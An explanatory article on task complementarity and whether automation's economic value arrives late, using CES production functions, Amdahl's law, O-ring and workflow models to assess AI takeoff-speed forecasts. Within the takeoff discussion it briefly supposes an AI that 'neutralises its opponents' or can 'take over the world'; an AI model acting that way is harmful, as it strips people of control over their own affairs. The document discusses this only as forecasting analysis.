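# Task complementarity and backloaded economic value from automation

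## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

Task complementarity is the degree to which the pieces of work that go into a product depend on one another. It matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence because AI takes over work piece by piece, and the pieces that people still do may limit total output. Suppose a process has ten steps, each of which takes one worker an hour, so ten workers make one unit an hour. Machines then take over nine of the steps and do them almost instantly. If the tenth worker carries on alone, output stays at one unit an hour. If the nine displaced workers can all learn the tenth step and move to it, output rises tenfold. If a machine then takes over the tenth step too, output no longer depends on how fast people work.

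Economists and AI researchers have drawn very different forecasts from examples like this. Some expect backloaded value, meaning that most of the output gain comes from automating the last tasks, so growth figures change little until late. Others expect AI to speed up growth visibly for years before it transforms the world. Still others, including the Stanford economist Charles Jones, expect the remaining human tasks to keep any acceleration slow throughout.

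### The doubling test

Takeoff is the transition from AI with modest effects to AI that transforms the world, and people who worry about it want to know whether economic growth will serve as a warning sign. World growth is now slow. According to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), the International Monetary Fund forecasts 3.1 percent for 2026, a rate at which output doubles in about 23 years.

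The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI is easier to build than the real thing, so someone will build it first, and it will already change the world. In the post *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he turned this into a test, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means average growth of 19 percent a year, while doubling in one means 100 percent. Despite the name, AI has large effects earlier in a slow takeoff than in a fast one, while it is still well short of its full power.

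The speed of takeoff affects how people should prepare. Scott Alexander (2022) explained in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that in a slow takeoff, everyone can see that something enormous is happening. Researchers can test AI systems that are still weaker than people, and governments have time to act, though no single group controls the outcome. In a fast takeoff, transformative AI might arrive while the conventional view is still that it is thirty years away, and safety methods would have to be ready in advance, without trial and error on the real systems.

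Christiano also used an argument about profit to answer the objection that scaling up a trained model could bring a sudden jump. If a developer can raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth it for someone to spend half that sum on an AI able to transform the world. On this argument, AI just short of transformative must already be very profitable, and the profits should show up in output. Those who think the value is backloaded can reply that an AI able to do nine tasks in ten may earn far less than nine tenths of what an AI able to do all ten would earn, because the tenth task still limits the output of the whole process. Most of the profit and growth would then come only when the last tasks are automated.

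Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also expects a fast takeoff. In a written exchange with Paul Christiano, he forecast growth of around 5 percent a year until the world abruptly ends (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). His reasons have more to do with sudden jumps in what AI can do, and with regulators who keep weaker AI out of use, than with the structure of production.

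Forecasts on the test remain divided. Christiano at first put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30 percent. In a later comment on the post *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, he raised it to between 40 and 50 percent, nearly all of it in cases close to the test's dividing line. Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval* (2018), a public forecasting question on the test, stood at 57 percent for a slow takeoff in April 2025, with 221 forecasters. Alexander had reported 69 percent three years earlier.

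Economic growth so far shows no clear sign of a transformation by AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows twelve indicators that should move if AI were about to transform the economy. As of July 1, 2026, the lab rated six of them, including output growth, as neutral and four as mild evidence. It rated two as strong evidence: capital's share of income, and the share of software and research in business assets. But both were rising long before current AI. The lab found no decisive evidence of transformation. Everyone in the dispute can accept that assessment, because the forecast of backloaded value predicts little change now and the other forecasts allow for it.

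### Whether output is the right thing to watch

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) objected to using economic growth to measure AI progress. He argued that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI would cause both that loss and faster growth, but they might be different advances with different delays. To speed up the world economy, AI has to be cheaper than human workers across many jobs, and firms have to build factories and robots. A single system might be enough to steer a political faction, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run.

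Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still on roughly its ancient trend, and growth picked up strongly only around 1850. He also described a case that the doubling test would misclassify. An AI as capable as a person, at $10,000 per hour of thought, neutralises its opponents while it is still too expensive to change the economy much. Output then doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so this counts as a slow takeoff under the test, although the decisive moment came before growth sped up. He would judge takeoff by other signs, such as whether small failures come before catastrophic ones and whether many different groups hold advanced AI.

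Kokotajlo did not think his scenarios settled the matter, and he allowed that growth might well come first. He later reported that Christiano remained unconvinced and expected AI products to be developed quickly enough to lift growth within months or a few years, before much better systems replaced them. Kokotajlo's objection leaves the economic question open, but it implies that even if growth accelerates years before the most powerful AI arrives, the warning could come too late to use.

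### Tasks, complements and bottlenecks

A task is one piece of work needed to make a product, whether a person or a machine does it. Two tasks are complements when more of one is worth little without more of the other, and substitutes when more of one can make up for less of the other. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) gives two examples of perfect complements: left and right shoes, which people want in equal numbers, and bicycle frames and wheels, which people want in a ratio of one frame to two wheels. Factory-made and handmade goods are close substitutes.

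The bottleneck, which Jones calls a weak link, is the scarce task that limits total output. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day. The vaccine arrives hardly any sooner, because design is no longer what delays it. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses the example of the desktop computer, which has 100 million times more transistors than people had at hand in the 1970s. Its users are not 100 million times more productive, since they still have to decide what to calculate.

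The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If the price of one task falls by 1 percent relative to another, buyers use about σ percent more of it relative to the other. For left and right shoes σ is 0, because nobody buys extra left shoes however cheap they become. Conversely, when a task becomes 1 percent more plentiful relative to another, its relative price falls by 1/σ percent. At σ = 0.5 the price falls by 2 percent, so the task's share of total spending shrinks. Food's share of spending fell in this way as farming improved. Likewise, a task that machines make abundant tends to become cheap and account for little of total spending, while spending shifts to whatever is still scarce.

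σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another, which is different from how easily a machine can replace a worker. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats the two separately. In its model, workers and machines are perfect substitutes within a single task, and a firm switches to the machine once it is cheaper, as when the combine harvester replaced people who threshed by hand. Substitution between tasks is hard. More threshing, for example, can't make up for a field that nobody has sown. The automated share, β (beta), is the fraction of tasks that machines do, and full automation means that no task in the process needs a person.

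### The production function

Economists combine these ideas in a production function with constant elasticity of substitution, which turns the quantities of the tasks into a quantity of output. For a finite number of tasks it reads:

Y = ( Σ αᵢ · Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) )^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, and Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done. The weight αᵢ (alpha) measures how much task i matters, and the weights here add up to 1. Σ means adding up the terms for all tasks. Jones and Tonetti use a continuous range of tasks and multiply the result by a term for general productivity, but the mechanism is the same.

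When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task in huge supply adds almost nothing to the sum and a scarce task adds a great deal. The outer exponent is also negative, so a larger sum means lower output. At σ = 0.5 both exponents equal −1, and output is the harmonic mean of the tasks. The formula is undefined at σ = 0 and σ = 1, so economists use its limits there. The limit at 0 is the smallest task quantity, and the limit at 1 is the geometric mean, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function.

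Suppose output depends on ten equally weighted tasks, each at a level of 1, so that output is also 1. Machines then multiply the levels of nine tasks, while the tenth stays at 1.

| Level of the nine automated tasks | Output at σ = 0 | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5.3 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 9.2 | 63 |
| No limit | 1 | 10 | No limit |

At σ = 0 the nine machines don't raise output at all. At σ = 0.5 they help a good deal at first, but output can never pass 10, however good they become. At σ = 1 output still falls to zero without the tenth task, but enough of the other nine can make up for any shortage of it. A process can do without a task altogether only when σ is above 1. A forecast depends more on σ as the machines improve. Moving from σ = 0.5 to σ = 1 raises output by about half when the nine tasks are at 10, and almost sevenfold when they are at 100.

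The table holds the tenth task fixed. Reallocation, the movement of workers and other resources from automated tasks to the remaining ones, would raise every figure in it. A constant σ is also a simplification. Trammell and Korinek note that the true value may vary with the quantities involved and change over time.

### Three claims about timing

People who call the value of automation backloaded may be making any of three claims, and the sections that follow test each of them.

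The most modest claim is that early gains are small relative to later ones. In the ten-step process, if workers move freely to the remaining steps, automating the first step raises output from 1 unit an hour to 1.11, and automating the ninth raises it from 5 to 10.

The example does not support the further claim that the early gains are small in absolute terms. An 11 percent gain in world output equals almost three and a half years of growth at the current rate. Even spread over a decade, it would add about one percentage point to annual growth, which statisticians would notice.

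The last claim, that gains arrive suddenly in calendar time, depends on how quickly machines take over successive tasks, which the production function does not specify. If firms needed ten years to automate the ninth step, the rise from 5 to 10 would be growth of 7 percent a year, which is fast by historical standards but far below what the doubling test requires.

Growth can also be sudden without complementarity. In his comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano considered an economy in which AI output adds to human output and triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI produces about as much as people do. By then the economy has doubled over the previous four years, so takeoff is slow. If AI output instead quadruples every year, which is equally smooth progress, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces only half as much as people. Over the previous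 four years, even with human output growing at an ordinary 3.1 percent a year, the economy has grown by only about two thirds, so takeoff is fast.

Christiano added that even modest complementarity between people and AI would slow takeoff considerably, because the two together would, early on, produce more than the sum of what each produces alone. Another commenter replied that complementarity is low enough to ignore. Complementarity brings gains forward compared with an economy in which AI merely adds its own output, which is the comparison Christiano makes. Defenders of backloaded value instead compare the mixed economy with a fully automated one, and by that comparison complementarity holds output down until the last human task is automated.

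## The case for backloaded value: how output responds as more tasks are automated

One version of the case uses the example of a quickly designed vaccine, from the 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Yudkowsky put most of the wait for a vaccine down to "bureaucratic time rather than technology time". If trials, approval and manufacture take 364 days after one day of design, an AI that designs the vaccine in an hour shortens the wait by 23 hours, or about a quarter of one percent. An AI that designs it instantly saves only one more hour.

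Yudkowsky saw the same obstacle across much of the economy. Flawless machine translation would remove only one of many barriers to trade and migration. He argued that governments could already raise world output enormously by opening their borders and letting people build houses. Laws obstruct both, and he expects them to obstruct AIs that build houses too. His forecast of ordinary growth until an abrupt end is consistent with this view, because weaker systems speed up steps that were already fast and only the most powerful AI can get around the slow ones.

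He allowed for exceptions. A company might sell a superhuman translator for six months and make a lot of money, though not enough to double world output. He could also imagine a group using fairly crude AI to persuade voters to open borders and permit construction, so that output doubled over four years. He thought this possible but contrived, and didn't think it would change the eventual outcome.

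### Amdahl's law

Other defenders of backloaded value rely more on arithmetic than on regulation. The commenter on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* who dismissed complementarity between people and AI cited Amdahl's law as a reason. They called this a crux and said that changing their mind about it would make a slow takeoff seem likely.

Amdahl's law comes from computer design. In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), the IBM engineer Gene Amdahl argued against relying on many processors working side by side. Programs spend part of their time on housekeeping, such as managing data, and those steps seemed impossible to run in parallel. Amdahl estimated that this overhead alone would limit a machine to between five and seven times the speed of sequential processing. Later writers turned his verbal argument into a formula.

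Applied to work, the formula is easy to derive. Let a worker's day be one unit of time, and let p be the share of it that goes to tasks a machine can take over. If the machine does those tasks s times as fast, the same day's work takes (1 − p) + p/s, so output per worker rises by the factor

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As the machine gets faster, p/s shrinks towards zero and the factor approaches 1/(1 − p), which is 2 when p is 50 percent, 10 when it is 90 percent and 100 when it is 99 percent. Automating the first half of the job therefore adds only as much output as the worker originally produced, while going from 90 to 99 percent adds 90 times that amount. Beyond a certain point, making the machine faster hardly helps. With p at 90 percent, a machine ten times as fast as the worker multiplies output by 5.3, and one a thousand times as fast multiplies it by 9.9.

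These figures assume that the worker spends all the saved time on the remaining tasks and that the product needs its tasks in fixed proportions (σ = 0). Even then, the law only partly supports the commenter. A person whose AI handles nine tenths of the job produces ten times as much as before, while the AI alone produces nothing because it can't finish anything. This is strong complementarity, and it looks small only in comparison with an AI that can do the whole job.

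The formula also shows that a very large speedup is possible only if almost all of the work gets faster. The 2025 post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applied this reasoning to *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI speeds up AI research fivefold once it can outdo the best human programmers, and eventually 2,000-fold. For a fivefold speedup, at most a fifth of the work can stay at its old speed, while for a 2,000-fold speedup the limit is 0.05 percent, or little more than a minute in a forty-hour week.

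The forecasters had already replied that an AI with excellent judgement about which experiments to run could more than double the pace of progress, even if running experiments takes half of researchers' time and gets no faster, because researchers would learn more from each experiment. This reply implies that σ is above 0, since better choices make up for a shortage of experiments. The post argued that research includes too many different activities for one to compensate for all the others. In the comments, however, its author accepted that the objection depended mainly on a misunderstanding of the forecast's milestones, which covered a much wider range of abilities than the author had supposed. If an AI can do every part of the research, no slow human share remains for the law to apply to.

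Amdahl thought the remaining bottlenecks in a computer were likely to be hard to remove, because engineers would already have dealt with the easy ones. He also noted that engineers had overcome one such obstacle after another.

### Workers who stay and workers who move

The production function with constant elasticity allows for values of σ other than 0. Let all tasks have equal weight and start at a level of 1, so that output is also 1. Machines then become infinitely productive at a share β of the tasks. With σ below 1, the terms for those tasks fall to zero. The sum inside the brackets shrinks from 1 to 1 − β. If the displaced workers do nothing else, and the other tasks therefore stay at 1, output becomes

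(1 − β)^(σ/(σ−1)) = (1/(1−β))^(σ/(1−σ))

Now let the displaced workers spread evenly over the tasks that remain. Each of those tasks gets 1/(1−β) times as much labour as before. Since output doubles when every remaining task doubles, it rises by that same factor again, and the exponent goes up by 1:

(1/(1−β))^(σ/(1−σ)) × 1/(1−β) = (1/(1−β))^(1/(1−σ))

The second expression comes from the task model of automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019). In that model, a fixed labour force concentrates on ever fewer tasks, so each worker's effect on output grows. At σ = 0, the second expression is Amdahl's law, while the first equals 1 for every β.

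The table uses σ = 0.3, the baseline value in the March 2026 version of Jones and Tonetti. Amdahl's law is there for comparison.

| Share of tasks automated | Output if workers stay | Amdahl's law | Output if workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 27 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 72 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 720 |

In every column, output rises faster as more tasks are automated, and the same holds for any σ between 0 and 1. In that sense the value of automation is always backloaded. It is most backloaded when workers move. On the way to 95 percent automation, the first half of the tasks then supplies only 2 percent of the total gain, against 13 percent when workers stay. But the early gains themselves are much larger when workers move. Output first doubles when machines do 38 percent of tasks, compared with 80 percent if workers stay.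 People who cite the steepness of the curve as a reason to expect no early growth are confusing the early share of the total gain with the size of the early gains.

Stronger complementarity is not enough to support the argument for backloaded value, because output rises by at least a minimum amount when displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. Even at σ = 0, automating half the tasks doubles output if everyone displaced can do the other half.

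The same distinction affects how to read some of the best-known statements of the weak-link view. Jones told an audience at Stanford in May 2026 that making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects. At σ = 0.3, output rises by a factor of 2.3 if workers stay and 15 if they move. Jones and Tonetti also consider an economy in which machines do 95 percent of tasks with infinite productivity and people will always do the rest. They suggest that people may go on doing some work for decades, such as caring for a confused dementia patient at night or running a kindergarten class. They apply the first formula, which assumes workers stay, and find that output rises by a factor of 20^(σ/(1−σ)), or 3.6 at their baseline. Elsewhere in the same work they let labour concentrate on the remaining tasks, which would make the factor 72.

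Over long periods, workers do seem to move. Jones and Tonetti used a language model to label lists of tasks by decade, and they estimate that the share of tasks in American private business done by people rather than machines fell from 67 percent in 1950 to 19 percent in 2023. With σ at 0.3, that fall should have made labour about six times as effective if workers moved, which is growth of 2.5 percent a year. If they had stayed where they were, growth would have been 0.7 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti measure the actual growth at 2.3 percent a year. This is a rough check, since it depends on the language model's labels and an assumed value of σ, but the result fits the second formula, in which workers move, far better than the first. However, much of the movement over those seven decades could have happened as older workers retired and younger ones chose other jobs, and AI may automate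 tasks too quickly for that.

The table also treats all tasks as equally demanding, which probably makes the early gains look too small. Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks machines take over next use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. If the first tenth of tasks takes up a fifth of all working time, automating it frees a fifth of the labour force. Output then rises by 38 percent instead of 16 if workers are free to move. The gain depends on the share of working time automated, as in Amdahl's law, so a simple count of tasks can mislead.

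### Infinite software and cognitive work

Nobody can observe β directly, so Jones and Tonetti restate the first formula in terms of spending. If the tasks that machines will do with infinite productivity now account for a share s of GDP, output rises to

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

For small shares, the gain is roughly s × σ/(1−σ). At σ = 0.5 this equals s, so a task that accounts for 2 percent of the economy adds about 2 percent to output when it becomes unlimited.

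Software is about 2 percent of American GDP. Infinite productivity in everything that software now does would raise GDP by less than 1 percent at σ = 0.3, about 2 percent at σ = 0.5, and only 6 percent even at σ = 0.75. Letting programmers move to other work would raise the gain at σ = 0.5 only from 2 percent to 4, because there are so few of them.

The result covers only the tasks that software already does. If better software also let machines take over bookkeeping or driving, s would also have to include the wages in those jobs, and the gain would be larger.

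For that reason the calculation for cognitive work is a better guide to AI. About two thirds of GDP goes to labour. Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for work that someone could do remotely on a computer, and that machines do all of that work with infinite productivity. With σ at 0.3, they estimate that automating this third of GDP raises output by about 18 percent (the formula gives closer to 19). Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, reports a similar calculation from the essay, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19 percent. The formula gives that figure at σ = 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) attributes to Jones and Tonetti's model.

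Conversable Economist infers from this that growth will look modest for a decade or two, since the change would take a few decades. Whether it does depends heavily on the pace of the change. Spread over thirty years, a gain of 19 percent adds about 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, which people could easily miss among normal fluctuations. Over ten years, the same gain would add nearly 1.8 points, which is large compared with the roughly 2 percent a year that income per person in the United States has grown for a century and a half.

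The calculation also holds every other task fixed, so all the people who did cognitive work drop out of production. Suppose instead that they move to the remaining human tasks and are worth as much there as they were before. Cognitive work and other labour each account for a third of GDP now, so the labour in those remaining tasks doubles. At σ = 0.3, the gain then rises from 19 percent to 48 percent.

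The increase in output would be even larger if the third of the economy that goes to equipment, buildings, land and the like could expand too. If every remaining input grew by half, output would rise by 78 percent. If that third stayed fixed, even an unlimited supply of labour in the remaining human tasks would raise output by only 60 percent, because labour would no longer be the scarce input.

### What can keep the early gains small

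The early gains are therefore small in absolute terms only if displaced workers cannot take up the remaining tasks or if something other than labour is scarce. Both can happen. An accountant whose work is automated can't become an electrician in a month, and many of the remaining tasks need a licence, physical strength or years of practice. If most displaced workers can't switch to those tasks, the column for workers who stay applies for a while, and automating half of all tasks adds 35 percent to output instead of 170 percent.

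Yudkowsky's vaccine is an example of the other kind of scarcity. People who no longer need to design vaccines can't speed up the approval of the next one, because a legal procedure and the time that trials take hold it up. Approval can still speed up when enough is at stake. Regulators authorised the first Covid vaccines within a year of the virus being identified, far faster than usual. This weakens Yudkowsky's claim that the American drug regulator kept to its leisurely pace during Covid, which he took as evidence that such procedures hardly bend even in an emergency.

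Regulation would also have to cover most of the economy to keep world output near its trend. Suppose the law keeps half of all tasks unchanged, the other half become ten times as productive, and no workers move between the two groups. At σ = 0.3, output still rises by 34 percent. If the law keeps nine tenths of tasks unchanged, output rises by less than 5 percent. Yudkowsky's forecast therefore requires either very wide legal barriers or very slow adoption where the law allows automation. He expects a lot of both, but he gave only examples of barriers and didn't estimate how much of world output they affect.

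The scarcity of land and natural resources is harder to relieve, as Conversable Economist points out, because AI will not create more of them. Land in particular limits output from the start, and each additional worker moved onto it adds less output than the last.

A shortage of machines, by contrast, mostly reduces the late gains from automation. Both formulas assume that machines are infinitely productive. Aghion and colleagues instead give the economy a finite stock of machines, which automation spreads over more and more tasks. Suppose the stock can do ten times as much work as the whole labour force. With σ at 0.3 and workers free to move, automating half the tasks still multiplies output by 2.7, as in the table. Automating 90 percent multiplies it by only 11, compared with 27 in the table. Past 91 percent, further automation would lower output, because each automated task would get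 less machine work than each remaining task gets from people, so firms would have no reason to continue. Investment in more chips or robots would ease this limit.

Bayesian Investor expects things like energy, rather than human labour, to be the main limits after about 2030, and argues that σ then stops mattering. That goes too far, since σ also determines how much an energy shortage limits the rest of the economy. But if robots can build power stations, the energy supply can grow as fast as they can build, whereas the supply of human workers grows slowly however productive the rest of the economy becomes. On this view, the last human tasks matter so much because they are the only bottleneck that machines can't relieve without doing the tasks themselves.

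## Why automating part of a job can save little time

Amdahl's law and the production function both assume that when a machine takes over one task, people can do each of the others exactly as before. Some factory work nearly fits this assumption. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a trial in which a robot took over cable soldering from an operator who also ran a nearby machine and inspected the finished motors. Soldering accounted for 163 of the 3,197 seconds needed to make a motor, so even a robot that soldered instantly would have raised output by only 5.4 percent. The robot raised the throughput of its own stage by 81 to 99 percent, and the engineers estimate that this raises the output of the whole process by about 5 percent. The operator had to correct two cable faults, but otherwise the other tasks went on as before.

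In many jobs, the tasks affect one another. A worker whose job is partly automated may do the remaining tasks better because there is more time for them, or worse because the automated tasks taught the worker something useful. Someone also has to check the machine's work. Economists have modeled each of these effects, and their models differ on whether most of the gain comes late in the automation process.

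### O-ring production

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after a rubber seal, called an O-ring, failed in one of its boosters. Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) takes its name from that seal. In Kremer's model, the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together, so one badly done task ruins the product, and a firm can't make up for a careless worker by hiring a second one. Kremer used the theory to explain why highly skilled people tend to work together, and why small differences in skill can come with large differences in pay.

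Suppose a product comes out right only if all 20 of its tasks are done correctly, and each task has the same, independent chance of success. If that chance is 95 percent, the product comes out right only 36 percent of the time (0.95 to the 20th power). If it is 99 percent, the product comes out right 82 percent of the time, and if it is 99.9 percent, 98 percent of the time.

This arithmetic gives firms a reason to keep people on tasks that a machine can usually do. If people succeed 95 percent of the time on each of 19 tasks and a machine succeeds 80 percent of the time on the other, the success rate of the whole job falls from 36 to 30 percent. But the arithmetic produces only mild backloading. If perfect machines replace people one task at a time, the success rate rises to 60 percent after ten tasks and 100 percent after twenty, so the first ten tasks add 24 percentage points and the last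 ten add 40.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, applied Kremer's theory to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over a task, the worker spends the freed time on the remaining tasks and does them better, which they call the focus mechanism. The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the model. A worker has h hours for n tasks, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it times a, the worker's productivity. With the hours spread evenly, output is

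(a·h/n)^n

If machines of quality θ (theta) take over k of the tasks, the worker has more time for each of the others, and output becomes

θ^k × (a·h/(n−k))^(n−k)

In a job with two tasks, one day of working time and a = 1, a person working alone spends half a day on each task, reaches a quality of 0.5 on both, and produces 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine does the first task at quality θ, the person can spend the whole day on the second and reach a quality of 1, so output equals θ. Leaving aside its cost, the machine is worth using once θ exceeds 0.25. This is half the quality the person reached on the first task, but the person's quality on the second task doubles, which makes up for the loss.

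Automating the second task as well requires a machine four times as good as one that was just worth using on the first. Output changes from θ to θ², which is an improvement only if θ is above 1, because the machine now replaces a person who gives the task a full day. At a quality of 0.9, the machine is nearly twice as good as the person originally was at either task, yet using it for both would lower output from 0.9 to 0.81.

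The gap widens as the number of tasks grows. The table applies the same equations to a job with ten tasks and shows the machine's quality relative to the worker's original quality, so 1 means equally good.

| Tasks automated | Output with a machine of quality 1 | Machine quality needed to take one more task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 39 | 1.05 |
| 8 | 25 | 2.5 |
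| 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | – |

A machine exactly as good as the worker should take over six of the ten tasks. Using it for all ten would return output to its original level. Handing over the last task would be justified only if the machine were at least ten times as good as the worker originally was.

This has two opposing effects on how backloaded the value is. Partial automation is worthwhile early, even with machines that are worse than people, which makes visible gains more likely long before full automation. But people keep the last tasks for longer, because they get better at them as their other tasks are automated. Full automation may therefore take a long time, but that need not mean stagnation in the meantime.

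The gains in the table are unrealistically large. In the model, quality grows in proportion to time without limit, but a tenth hour of proofreading improves a letter very little. If ten times as much time only doubles a task's quality, the peak gain falls from 39-fold to threefold, and a machine twice as good as the worker originally was can take over the last task. The focus mechanism also adds little where quality is already high. If a product already comes out right 98 percent of the time, extra care can add only two percentage points.

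### Costs, wages and the last task

The cost of machines also affects how firms adopt them. Gans and Goldfarb found that firms may need to automate several tasks together even when machines improve smoothly. In the ten-task job, suppose each machine is as good as the worker and costs three times the job's original output to rent. Measured in units of that original output, automating one task adds 1.6 but costs 3, and automating two adds 5.0 but costs 6. Automating three adds 11.1 and costs 9, so the firm comes out ahead. If machine quality instead rises gradually from a low level, the firm automates nothing until quality reaches 0.87 and then automates five tasks at once, which an outsider could mistake for a sudden advance in the technology.

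A follow-up paper, *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026), studies how firms divide tasks among jobs. Steady technical progress mostly changes the content of jobs gradually. Sudden reorganisation comes when the number of jobs changes, or when standard interfaces make it easy to pass work along.

Partial automation can also raise pay. In the two-task job, a machine of quality 0.9 raises output from 0.25 to 0.9. If the machine costs 0.1 to rent, the worker and the firm have 0.8 to divide, over three times what the worker produced alone. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices, which add up a job's tasks to estimate how much of it AI could do, overstate how many workers AI will displace.

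Higher pay, however, gives the firm a stronger reason to automate the last task. Let w be the wage and r the rent of each machine. With one machine and one person the firm earns θ − w − r, and with two machines it earns θ² − 2r. It replaces the person once w − r exceeds θ − θ², which is only 0.09 at θ = 0.9. A worker who has captured most of the gain from the first machine and earns about 0.7 costs far more than that. So the last task stays human for longer when judged by output per job, but wages can reverse that result. Output per job falls slightly when the firm switches, but the firm no longer needs a person for each copy of the process, so it can run as many copies as it has machines and customers for.

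Imas makes a similar point about investment. If a firm spends $10 million to automate one of a worker's 20 tasks, it saves only some of the worker's time. If that task is the only one left, the firm saves the whole wage. Firms therefore have most to gain from automating jobs with few core tasks, such as long-haul driving, even where exposure indices rank them below jobs with many core tasks, such as management consulting. A reader of the post commented that workers with many tasks become more and more valuable, then suddenly lose that value.

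Until then, whether a more productive worker keeps the job depends on demand. Imas gives the example of a firm with ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each worker becomes able to make ten and customers still want only ten a day, the firm needs only one worker. If the lower price brings in enough new customers, the firm hires more workers.

### Workflows

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, illustrates the focus mechanism with a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents and can give more care to strategy. The extra time improves the strategy, but a lawyer who hasn't read the documents may know less about the case, which would weaken it.

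In *Workflows and Automation*, the economist Philip Trammell models how doing one task makes a worker more productive at related ones. This effect may be why employers hire people for whole jobs instead of paying them by the task. A workflow is a group of tasks in which these effects are strong. Automating the first few tasks in a workflow adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the rest.

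Trammell's example, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity*, is a programmer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing code and half debugging it. An AI that takes over the writing frees four hours, but the programmer then has to debug unfamiliar code. If that takes one and a half times as long, debugging fills six hours and the AI saves two. If it takes twice as long, debugging fills all eight hours and the AI saves nothing. If it takes even longer, the programmer would do better to keep writing the code by hand.

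Once an AI can also debug, nobody needs to be familiar with the code, and all eight hours become free. If debugging takes twice as long without that familiarity, all of the gain therefore comes from automating the second half of the job. Under Amdahl's law, automating the first half would have doubled output.

A small change to Amdahl's formula covers other cases. If machines take over a share p of the worker's time and each remaining task takes m times as long, output per worker rises by the factor

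1 / ((1 − p) × m)

When half the job is automated (p = 50 percent), the gain disappears if the remaining tasks take twice as long (m = 2). At 90 percent, they would have to take ten times as long, and a worker who took five times as long would still produce twice as much as before. Lost familiarity can therefore easily cancel the gain from automating the first half of a job, but it would have to be very severe to cancel the gain from automating nearly all of it. The model strongly supports the claim that early gains are small, but gives weaker support to the claim that gains stay small until the last task is automated.

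Lost familiarity can also cancel the focus mechanism. In the two-task job, suppose a worker who hands over the first task becomes half as good at the second for any given amount of time. A full day on the second task then yields a quality of 0.5 instead of 1, and output is 0.5 × θ. The machine is now worth using only if θ is above 0.5, so it has to be better than the worker at the first task. Which effect is stronger varies by job. Someone who no longer fills in time sheets loses little knowledge, while a programmer who no longer writes the program may lose a lot.

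Trammell adds an effect that makes late automation even more valuable. Machines may also learn by doing, and they can share what they learn across more kinds of tasks than any one person can cover. Automating two jobs would then raise output by more than twice as much as automating one. The economics blog Marginal Revolution cites his work as a reason to expect growth to take off much more slowly than the power of the AI models suggests, but still predicts that change will eventually come all at once. It gives no date, and one can't be calculated from Trammell's model or the production function.

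### Does using AI make people worse at debugging?

As evidence for the effect, Trammell cited a randomised experiment in Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). The participants were 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who had used Python at least weekly for over a year but did not know Trio, a library for programs that handle several operations at once. After a warm-up, each engineer had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio. One group had an AI assistant that could see their code and would write the correct solution on request. The other group worked without it. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

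Engineers with the AI assistant took about 23 minutes on average and those without it about 25, a difference that could easily be chance. But the AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for the other group, and the gap was largest on debugging questions. According to Anthropic, which published the study, the group without AI ran into more errors while working, and resolving those errors probably taught them to debug.

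Results varied with how people used the assistant. Four engineers who handed it all the coding finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, but scored only 39 percent. Two others had it write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the result. They took 24 minutes and scored 86 percent. These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own ways of working, so the comparison can't establish what caused the difference. It does suggest that people can use AI and still understand the code if they spend most of the saved time learning how it works.

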